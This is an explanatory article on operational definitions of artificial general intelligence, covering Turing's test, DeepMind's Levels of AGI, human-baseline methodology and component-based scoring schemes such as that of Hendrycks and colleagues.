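# Operational definitions of artificial general intelligence: human-level ability, learning speed and how the wording is revised

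## What an operational definition of AGI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with abilities about as broad as a human's, rather than one that does a single job, such as playing chess. People disagree on a more precise definition. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) observes that few definitions have operational content, and that people who argue over whether AGI has arrived often use different definitions without saying so. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a similar view. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. Nobody can check their claims without knowing what would make them false.

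An operational definition fills that gap. It states the test or measurement by which one decides whether a term applies.

### Defining by measuring

Operational definitions go back to the Harvard physicist P. W. Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman worked at pressures so high that every known gauge broke down, and so had to ask what "pressure" meant where the old ways of measuring it failed. In a 1927 book, Bridgman answered that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations for measuring it. The main example was length. We measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler, but the distance to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. Bridgman thought that, strictly, these are two concepts and should have two names. Physicists may keep the single name "length" for practical reasons, as long as the two methods give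 the same number wherever both work.

Philosophers now mostly reject this as a theory of meaning, but its practical warning still holds, including for AGI. People who run different tests under one name may be measuring different things, so they need to check whether the results agree.

Small details of how a test is run can also affect whether a system meets a definition. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system has to work out what the goal is. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If someone defined AGI only as a score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3, it would be correct to say that Astra meets the definition and also correct to say that it doesn't.

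A description of a concept can be useful without providing a way to test whether a system fits it. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, a formula that *Pathways to AGI* (2026) considers powerful for building theory. One can accept this formula and still not know whether a particular program is intelligent. The phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" has the same problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) lists what it leaves open: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Specifying these details and adding a rule for passing turns the description into an operational definition, which a system can pass or fail.

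### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) took this approach to machine thought in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, long before anyone spoke of AGI. He argued that it would be absurd to answer the question "Can machines think?" by studying how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", because that would turn the question into an opinion poll.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he asked whether a digital computer could do well in a game. An interrogator exchanges messages with two hidden players, a human and a computer, and has to tell which is which. The messages are typed, so voice and appearance play no part. The computer tries to pass for the human, while the human tries to help the interrogator. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying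 the players correctly after five minutes.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of the Turing test in which each interrogator held five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, to be the human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, reached 56%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%, and GPT-4o reached 21%. GPT-4o can do vastly more than ELIZA, so their similar scores are a problem for anyone who treats the test as a measure of intelligence. Much of the score must depend on how well a program imitates a person and on whether it has been told to.

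Whether GPT-4.5 passed *Turing's* test is harder to settle than the paper's title suggests. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which surveys claims from IBM's Watson to ChatGPT-4, no reported test met Turing's terms. Turing replaced a vague question with a much more precise one, but the entry also notes that he fixed neither the length of the game nor the number of rounds, and that commentators disagree on the scoring. Some take his 70 per cent forecast as the pass mark and others require a machine to do better than chance; GPT-4.5 meets both standards. A third group compares the interrogator's errors with those in a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, which requires a second experiment.

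### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

Turing allowed that a machine could fail the imitation game and still think. Slow arithmetic would soon give away a man pretending to be a computer, and a machine might likewise do something that counts as thinking but looks nothing like what a person does.

A condition is *necessary* for AGI if every AGI meets it, and *sufficient* if every system that meets it is AGI. *Evidence* is weaker than a sufficient condition because it only makes it more probable that a system is AGI. On the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's interpretation, Turing considered success in the imitation game sufficient but not necessary for thinking, so he did not offer it as a definition, which would have to be both. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him as saying in a 1952 BBC broadcast, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

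A test of a necessary condition can only rule systems out. Learning is one such condition in *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024), which takes as an axiom that anything intelligent can learn. A pocket calculator cannot learn, so by this axiom it is not intelligent, however fast it multiplies. Xu also considers breadth necessary for general intelligence, but not sufficient, because programmers could in principle supply the solutions to a great many problems and leave the machine nothing to learn.

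The standard objection to treating any test of behaviour as sufficient for intelligence is a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* calls Blockhead. Blockhead looks and talks like a person, but it is controlled by a gigantic table that stores a response to every input it could receive at each moment of its life. It would pass any conversation test, yet Block says it is no more intelligent than a toaster. A defender of the test can deny that Blockhead is possible or accept that it has some intelligence. It is easier to treat a pass as good evidence of intelligence rather than proof, since nobody expects to meet a machine with such a table.

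In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose comparing systems with people on ten broad cognitive faculties. They are similarly cautious about their own scheme. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile of the human sample on all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

### Ng's revision of the test

Most tests of AI today are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. To judge whether a system has passed, researchers also need a threshold, the score at which a system passes.

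In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) objects that developers end up tuning their systems, at least indirectly, to public test sets, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He also finds Turing's original game inadequate. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that staged the game, programs did well by imitating human typing errors.

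Ng's replacement, the "Turing-AGI Test", keeps the judge but changes the task. The test subject, either a computer or a skilled professional, gets a machine with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. The subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls with continuing feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

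This test is much closer to what employers care about than a five-minute chat, and it usefully includes a period of training. Ng argues that a machine as intelligent as people should surely be able to do such work, which makes passing a necessary condition for AGI. But Ng also hopes that developers who pass will be able to claim AGI, which requires passing to be sufficient. Competence in a call centre falls far short of "any intellectual task that a human can", the wording Ng gives for a reasonable definition of AGI. The judge's freedom to choose the job is meant to close this gap, because a system must be ready for many jobs if its job isn't revealed in advance. That works only over many trials with different judges, and Ng doesn't specify how many. Another drawback is that two systems that face different judges don't take the same test.

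### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud defines it as AI that equals or outdoes the human brain "in complexity and speed", can gather general knowledge and reason from it, and could replace a person in almost any part of "industrial or military operations" that requires intelligence. Burnell and colleagues quote this passage without the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition sound more abstract than it was. Gubrud was thinking of machines that could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle, whether or not they were conscious.

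In the phrase "complexity and speed", "speed" seems to refer to the hardware, since Gubrud goes on to remark that electronic components pass signals a million times faster than neurons do. The definition does not require a system to learn at any particular speed. If anything, Gubrud regarded learning time as a burden that machines could avoid, because one can copy a trained machine without another twenty years of education.

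The term spread by a different route. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI" and asking friends for a less controversial one. Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, and the two accounts also give different years for the book. The book's definition is a description in the sense above. It describes systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, but it does not specify what degree is reasonable.

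In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term arose around 2000, when some researchers thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a slight on everyone else in the field. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different problems require different abilities, which can conflict. Goertzel concedes that no real system will be totally general, but says some are more general than others. Mitchell adds that the common definitions dropped physical work when robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.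 Ng's example of a remote worker fits this narrower meaning.

### How language models learn

Most systems in current arguments about AGI are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights, that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. In *fine-tuning*, they adjust the weights further, using selected examples or feedback on the model's answers, so that it follows instructions or does a certain kind of work well.

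In *learning from the prompt*, a user puts instructions or a few worked examples into the text the model receives, and the model picks up the pattern and applies it. The effect is gone when the next conversation begins, unless some other part of the system stores that text.

The difference affects how Xu's necessary condition applies to language models. Xu holds that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training and none afterwards. Someone who counts learning from the prompt as learning will disagree about language models, because they can learn this way after training.

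### Four units of achievement

Definitions of AGI differ most in what they count. Aguilera Briones calls this the unit of achievement and sorts definitions by it, because two definitions can both use the phrase "human-level" and still measure different things. Most definitions use one of four units.

The most familiar kind of operational definition measures task performance by counting results. A system that translates a contract, corrects a program and summarises a medical study better than most people would has three successes, however it achieved them. The weak point is the list of tasks, which the person making the claim often gets to choose. Aguilera Briones puts Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" in a family of its own because it grades breadth separately from performance, but it still mainly grades how well systems do at tasks.

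An economic substitution definition counts the work that people no longer need to do. For example, an insurer might be able to hand all its claims to a system that processes them more cheaply and with no loss of quality. OpenAI's charter uses this kind of definition when it refers to "most economically valuable work". However, market effects are an imperfect guide to cognition, because a machine may displace a worker merely by being cheap.

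One way to define AGI operationally is to draw up a profile of abilities, as a psychologist would, by testing memory, reasoning, perception and other abilities separately and comparing each score with people's. Hendrycks and colleagues do this, using a well-educated adult as the standard. Because each ability is scored separately, excellent reasoning does not automatically make up for a missing memory.

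The last unit is learning efficiency, which is how François Chollet defines intelligence. If two beginners learn the same unfamiliar board game, and one plays well after five games while the other needs five thousand, the first has learned more efficiently, even if they end up equally strong.

Suppose a language model works as an office assistant, and its developer has stopped changing its weights and has given it no way to store past conversations. The developer tests it on three hundred office tasks, from drafting contracts to checking accounts, and it beats the typical well-educated adult on every one. The assistant is AGI under a definition based on task performance, if those three hundred tasks are the agreed list. It fails a definition based on a profile of abilities that includes long-term memory, because if a psychologist tells it twenty names on Monday and asks for them in a new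 conversation on Tuesday, it can't recall any. It may also fail a definition based on learning efficiency, if it still plays a newly invented board game badly after fifty rounds when most people can play it after five. We can't yet say whether it meets a definition based on economic substitution, because nobody has found out whether a firm could run on it without the staff.

Aguilera Briones found the same pattern for a common claim between 2023 and 2025, that the language models of the day were already AGI because they outdid a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass on task performance if the list of tasks was favourable. It did not pass on ability profile or learning efficiency, and the economic evidence was missing. A supporter can reply that a system that does most of an educated adult's paid work should not also have to match that adult's memory. The reply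 has some force, but it is an argument for choosing one unit over another, and further tests of the system would not settle that choice.

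## The human in "human-level"

Definitions of AGI usually set the bar by comparison with people, whichever unit of achievement they use. Microsoft describes the common view of AGI as AI that can match "human performance at all tasks", and Google DeepMind speaks of AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* points out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over everybody, or humanity as a whole. These bars are very different. In chess, for example, it is easy to write a program that beats a randomly chosen adult, but it took decades to write one that beats the world champion.

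### What the phrase leaves open

Anyone who tests whether a system is "human-level" has to specify which people it is compared with (the *reference population*), the tasks, and the conditions, including time, practice, pay and help from tools. They also have to specify how high in the group the system must score (the *percentile*). The system is then human-level on a task if, under those conditions, it scores at least as well as the person at the chosen percentile of the reference population. At the 90th percentile, for example, it does better than 90 in every 100 of those people.

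Definitions of AGI use at least six human standards, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- An *unskilled adult* has never learned the task. Asked to translate Finnish, this person scores roughly zero.
- The *median adult* is the middle scorer in a sample of all adults. On most specialised tasks the median adult is also unskilled.
- A *skilled adult* has the ability in question, though someone must decide how much of it is enough.
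- A *well-educated adult* has had a broad schooling. Hendrycks and colleagues use this standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), where an AGI must match such a person's "cognitive versatility and proficiency". A well-educated historian may still know very little chemistry.
- An *expert* does the task professionally or does research on it.
- *All humans combined* can mean the best individual at each task, or it can mean many people working together. A system that outperforms every engineer one at a time might still lose to a thousand engineers who cooperate for a year.

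### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, tried to replace the single bar with a scale. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests, from Turing's game to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A definition should:

- judge what a system can do, however it does it
- require both good performance and generality
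- cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, without requiring a robot body
- count what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has deployed it
- use tasks that people value in real life
- mark stages along the way rather than a single finish line

*Performance* (depth) is how well a system does a given task compared with people. *Generality* (breadth) is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. The performance scale has six levels.

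| Level | Human comparison | Narrow systems placed at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
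| 4: Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and competing models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics. They therefore rated these models "Emerging AGI" overall.

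"Levels of AGI" identifies Competent AGI (Level 2) as the closest match to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter corresponds better to Level 4. Two organisations could therefore both say they are waiting for AGI and mean systems two levels apart.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability because people can choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. Their autonomy scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, to AI as an independent agent.

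The consultancy Forrester used "competent" in a different sense in September 2026, when it declared that GPT-6 Astra was AGI at the "competent" stage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies the firm's own criteria, such as whether a system can build tools and refine its actions using memory. It does not compare Astra with a sample of people or give a percentile, so its verdict does not place Astra at Level 2 of DeepMind's scale.

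The scale is much more precise about performance than about generality. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark and leave open which tasks belong on the list, whether some are compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything. Aguilera Briones adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further.

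Another limitation is that generality has only two columns, narrow and general. A system that is Competent at 5% of cognitive tasks and one that is Competent at 45% both count as Emerging AGI if they are Emerging at the rest, although the second is far broader. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into several levels.

### Who counts as skilled

Levels 2 to 4 compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. The restriction makes sense because writing better English than people who don't know the language would not show that a system writes well.

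But the rule gives every task its own reference population. Many people can write English, most of them without special training, while nearly all of the few who can read cuneiform have studied it for years. The 50th percentile is therefore a much higher standard for cuneiform than for English prose. A Competent AGI also has to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming and the median tax adviser at tax, which hardly any real person could do.

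Even Morris and colleagues do not always keep to the rule. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people could draw, but this compares it with the general public. The Expert level requires it to do better than 90% of people who can draw, which is much harder.

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, including Morris, proposed instead using one group of people for every task. The group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. They want a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability, but set a minimum level of schooling because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire through education and by adulthood. The people would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system, and the result for each ability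 would be the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

Using the same sample of people for every task makes scores easier to compare across tasks, but it lowers the standard on any task that only a few people train for. Evaluators still have to choose which country or region the sample represents.

Suppose researchers write a 100-question test on tax law, and a system answers 60 questions correctly. They give the same test to 1,000 adults who fit Burnell and colleagues' description and to 200 professional tax advisers. The system beats 970 of the adults but only 20 of the advisers, so it is at the 97th percentile of the first group and the 10th percentile of the second.

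On the Levels of AGI scale, the system's rating depends on who counts as "skilled" at tax. If only professional advisers do, the system falls far short of Competent and is rated Emerging. Suppose instead that anyone who fills in their own tax return counts as skilled, and that 300 of the 1,000 adults qualify, including all 30 who beat the system. With the same 60 correct answers, the system then outperforms 270 of the 300, or 90%, and is rated Expert.

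The right comparison depends on what one wants to know. A firm that might replace its advisers with an AI system needs to know how the system compares with those advisers. Someone who wants help with a tax return and would otherwise do it alone learns more from a comparison with ordinary adults.

### What goes wrong with human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same tasks as the AI system, under stated conditions. Many benchmarks don't have one. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 146 papers presented a human baseline and 305 did not.

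Existing human baselines are often weak. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that researchers often used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and did not report how uncertain their results were.

Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that had introduced benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a person or a model answers a question about a picture. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

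Kang and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 153 people and 960 image-question pairs from ten benchmarks. They showed images either for 80 milliseconds, which is enough to get the gist of a scene but usually too short for an eye movement, or for as long as the person wanted. They showed the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

In the main online study, each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get 50% right. People who glimpsed the image without knowing the question got 66.9% right. People who knew the question and took their time got 81.0%. On one of the ten benchmarks, the conditions changed accuracy by 24 points.

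Kang and colleagues tested 20 models on the same questions. Thirteen beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six beat the people who had the question and unlimited time. Someone could truthfully report either number as the count of models that outperform humans.

The answer format also affected human accuracy, which fell by 16 to 21 points on 192 of the items when people chose among the original two to five answers instead of two. Some of that drop came from fewer lucky guesses, but giving people two options and the models five would still distort a comparison.

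Even the easiest of the four conditions does not show the limit of human ability. The published human score on V\*, a benchmark about fine detail in large images, is 98.95%, but people in Kang and colleagues' best condition scored only 60.6% on a sample of its items. The comparison is rough because the items and answer formats differ. However, Kang and colleagues' participants could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on the screen, so a model could "beat humans" on such a test because the humans could not see the images well enough. Kang and colleagues recommend that researchers show people the question first, let them take their time, and either allow zooming or state that the screen limited the score.

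### How many people, and which ones

Sample size limits which percentiles researchers can measure. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive capabilities, uses 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers as its human groups, so each person accounts for more than eight percentile points within a group. Keeping the groups separate avoids averaging high-school students with engineers. The test conditions are also unusually explicit. People may take up to about five hours and use pen and paper, calculators and dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots.

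Measuring high percentiles requires far larger samples. A random sample of 12 people has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of including anyone from the top 1% of their population. For a 95% chance, researchers need about 300 people. Level 4 on DeepMind's scale requires the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. To measure this directly, researchers would have to recruit hundreds of skilled people for each task, which would be extremely expensive in fields like surgery or patent law.

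Some researchers use the best human attempt instead, which makes the baseline depend on how many people tried. The best of *n* people chosen at random outperforms, on average, a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the population. That is the 67th percentile for two people and the 92nd for 12. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their sample, but they prefer the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

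*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments. At least two experts try each task, and the best attempt is used as the expert baseline. If only two do, the baseline reflects a fairly good expert and may be well below the best in the field.

In other respects, *TasteVal* gives its experts generous conditions. The 24 participants already had research experience directly related to their tasks, but each still got between 4 and 16 hours of paid time to study the field and write a short literature review. This is closer to how an expert would really prepare than starting the task immediately. The participants then worked with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

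Adding more people to a skewed sample does not correct the skew. *PICon* (2026) tests whether AI systems playing a persona keep their answers consistent under questioning. Its human baseline comes from 63 people, each paid $30. The researchers recruited them by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. They added people in five waves and stopped when the averages no longer changed significantly from one wave to the next.

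This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The researchers compared each whole pool with the previous one, and the final pool of 63 included all 53 people from the pool before it, so the ten newcomers could hardly have changed the average much. The researchers also acknowledge that snowball recruitment limits how representative the group is, even if its average is steady.

Better reporting would at least let readers see such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls on developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how long they spent. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why. Developers should also report pay, because it affects how hard people try. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) covers people who label data for language research rather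 than people who sit tests, but it found a similar gap, with papers describing recruitment and expertise much more fully than training or pay.

### Is "human-level" a coherent criterion?

Better samples would not satisfy everyone. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI at all. With its unstated first premise added, the argument runs as follows:

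1. "This system performs at the level of a human" has a definite meaning only if there is a fixed human standard.
2. People differ greatly in ability, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools.
3. There is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities, and no fixed allowance of time and other resources.
4. Therefore "human-level" has no well-defined reference point.
5. Even if researchers agreed on a representative baseline, human ability is not general in any formal sense. People are good at what their surroundings prepared them for, such as working out what a speaker implies, and bad at other things, such as very long sums.
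6. Therefore a system that matched people would not thereby have general intelligence.

Majumdar concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and is of no use as a theoretical definition.

Premises 2 and 3 are true, and step 4 is correct about the bare phrase. But the phrase is incomplete rather than incoherent, and it can be completed by stating a standard of comparison. People also differ in height, yet "taller than 90% of Dutch women" is clear. Percentiles exist to describe groups whose members differ. The standard has to be stated, but not everybody has to accept it.

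Majumdar's own definition of AGI shows how to state one. Majumdar writes AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), which means that system *A* is AGI relative to a family of tasks *T*, a distribution *μ* that gives each task its weight, a performance measure *Π* and a budget of resources *B*. One of the conditions, breadth, requires that

P(*Π* ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

for a task drawn from *μ*. In words, the system must score at least *θ* on all but a fraction *δ* of the tasks, by weight.

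The formula can also include a comparison with people. Let the score be 1 if the system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a task, and 0 otherwise. With *θ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.1, the condition requires the system to do so on at least 90% of the tasks. This is DeepMind's Competent level with the task list and pass mark that DeepMind's definition lacks.

Premise 5 sets a standard that nothing could meet. It counts people's uneven performance across tasks against them, but Majumdar also proves that whether *any* system is AGI can depend on the choice of tasks. If a system does better on one task than on another, a tester can always pick the one it does worse on. People who use "human-level" as a yardstick can want a system about as broad as a person without believing that humans can do everything.

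Majumdar's warning about the mix of tasks is more useful. According to the paper's abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can make a system stop being AGI. The proof supports a weaker claim, that a tiny change is enough only for a system already close to the pass mark. If a system is allowed to fail 10% of the tasks and currently fails none, testers have to move more than 10% of the weight onto tasks it can't do before it fails the breadth condition. Even so, a claim of human-level ability should come with the list of tasks, their weights and a description of the people used for comparison.

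Romero and colleagues offer a constructive answer to the problem of which people to choose: use everyone. They rate the difficulty of a question by *p*, the proportion of the world's population who would answer it correctly under exam conditions. The level of the question is

*L* = −log*_B_*(*p*),

where *B* is the base of the logarithm, unrelated to Majumdar's budget. If the base is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A tax question that one adult in 50 can answer would be at about level 1.7. If half of all tax advisers can answer it, the same formula applied to advisers alone would give only 0.3. A single world population removes that discrepancy and puts very different tests on one scale.

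Nobody has given these tests to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues estimate *p*. They start from real results, including those of the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and ask it to predict the rate for the world's population, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and language. To check the method, they used the results of subgroups to predict those of whole samples, and the best versions of the prompt had low errors.

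That check covers only populations with test results. The final step, extrapolating from test takers to everyone alive, still depends on the language model's judgement.

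## Which cognitive abilities are required

Nobody can test a system on every cognitive task, so a definition that requires generality needs a shorter list of abilities to represent the rest. The choice of abilities can decide whether a system qualifies. For example, a model that retains nothing between conversations fails if long-term memory is required, but could still qualify if the list leaves it out.

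In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a detailed list of cognitive abilities, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published another in March 2026. Both lists have ten headings and draw on research into the human mind, but they divide the abilities differently, and only one includes speed.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. Broad abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems, are below it, and each covers several narrow ones, such as induction (working out a rule from examples) or associative memory (linking a name to a face).

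The evidence for the hierarchy comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many test scores with a few hidden quantities. Suppose a thousand people take three vocabulary tests and three picture puzzles. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on the other two, and likewise for the puzzles, but vocabulary scores predict puzzle scores only weakly. A psychologist could explain this pattern with two factors, one for verbal knowledge and one for reasoning about shapes.

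In the simplest case, a person's score on one test, measured relative to the average, is

*x* = *λF* + *e*.

Here *F* is the person's level on the factor, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is everything specific to the test, including luck. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The psychologist looks for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once. The factors usually correlate with each other too, so repeating the analysis on the factors gives the higher levels of the hierarchy.

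Hendrycks and colleagues consider the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model the best-validated model of human intelligence. It draws on more than a century of factor analysis, and since the late 1990s almost all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time have been revised to follow it more closely.

Factor analysis finds the ways in which people differ. An ability that everyone has to about the same degree produces no differences in scores and therefore no factor, however essential it is. For example, nearly every adult knows whether they ate breakfast today or only planned to, so a question about it would be useless in a human intelligence test, but it could still be a good question for a machine.

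Among people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other cognitive tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this need not be true of AI systems, so they give reasoning no more weight than any other broad ability. They also cite research that found a strong correlation between AI systems' capabilities and the amount of computing used in pretraining. A factor analysis of AI models might therefore mostly reflect how much computing went into each one.

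Some items on the list do not come from CHC. The paper's appendix matches most of its tests to a named CHC ability, but not those for planning, theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want) or avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These are sensible additions for testing AI, but the long record of research on human test scores is not evidence for them.

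### Ten components and their scores

*A Definition of AGI* assigns ten percentage points to each of ten components and counts a total of 100% as AGI. Each component is split into parts worth between one and six points, and each part has its own rule.

Science is worth two points. A system earns one point if it is proficient in physics, chemistry or biology, and both points if it is proficient in any two. It can show proficiency in chemistry by getting the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit.

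Induction is worth four points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person works out which shape is missing from a grid. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles and present them both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. For each format, a system gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points from the 90th upwards.

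Other rules are closer to all or nothing. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system needs more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clock faces. To earn any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, it must answer the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark without searching the internet and hallucinate on fewer than 5% of them.

These rules use "well-educated adult" for several different human standards. The matrices use percentiles of a human population, while the speed tests use the average well-educated adult. A top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among test takers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree is not enough to reach it. For example, a history graduate who never studied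 multivariable calculus would lose a point.

The table gives a sample item for each component and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Component (10% each) | Sample item | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
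| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Reproduce a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
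| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Listen to a rhythm and repeat it | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Close the tabs in a browser one by one with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero on both because the version that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could not process images or sound. Another 13 points come from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 had what researchers call a *jagged profile*, with full marks in some components and very low scores in others. Speed and memory storage account for 17 of the 43 points it lacked.

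*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples but does not set a fixed test. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Two graders may therefore reach different totals, so the totals are less exact than they look. The lack of a fixed test makes the definition harder to train for and slower to go out of date, but it also makes the measurement depend partly on the grader's judgement, which an operational definition is supposed to minimise.

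### Why memory storage scored zero

GPT-5 could recall a very large number of facts from its training, which counts towards general knowledge and memory retrieval. It could also use information from earlier in a conversation, which counts towards working memory or reading. Neither ability counts as long-term memory storage.

To test storage, an evaluator gives the system some new information, lets it go through other experiences, and asks about the information in a new session. The delay is usually equivalent to 48 hours or a week of experience. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points among three kinds of memory:

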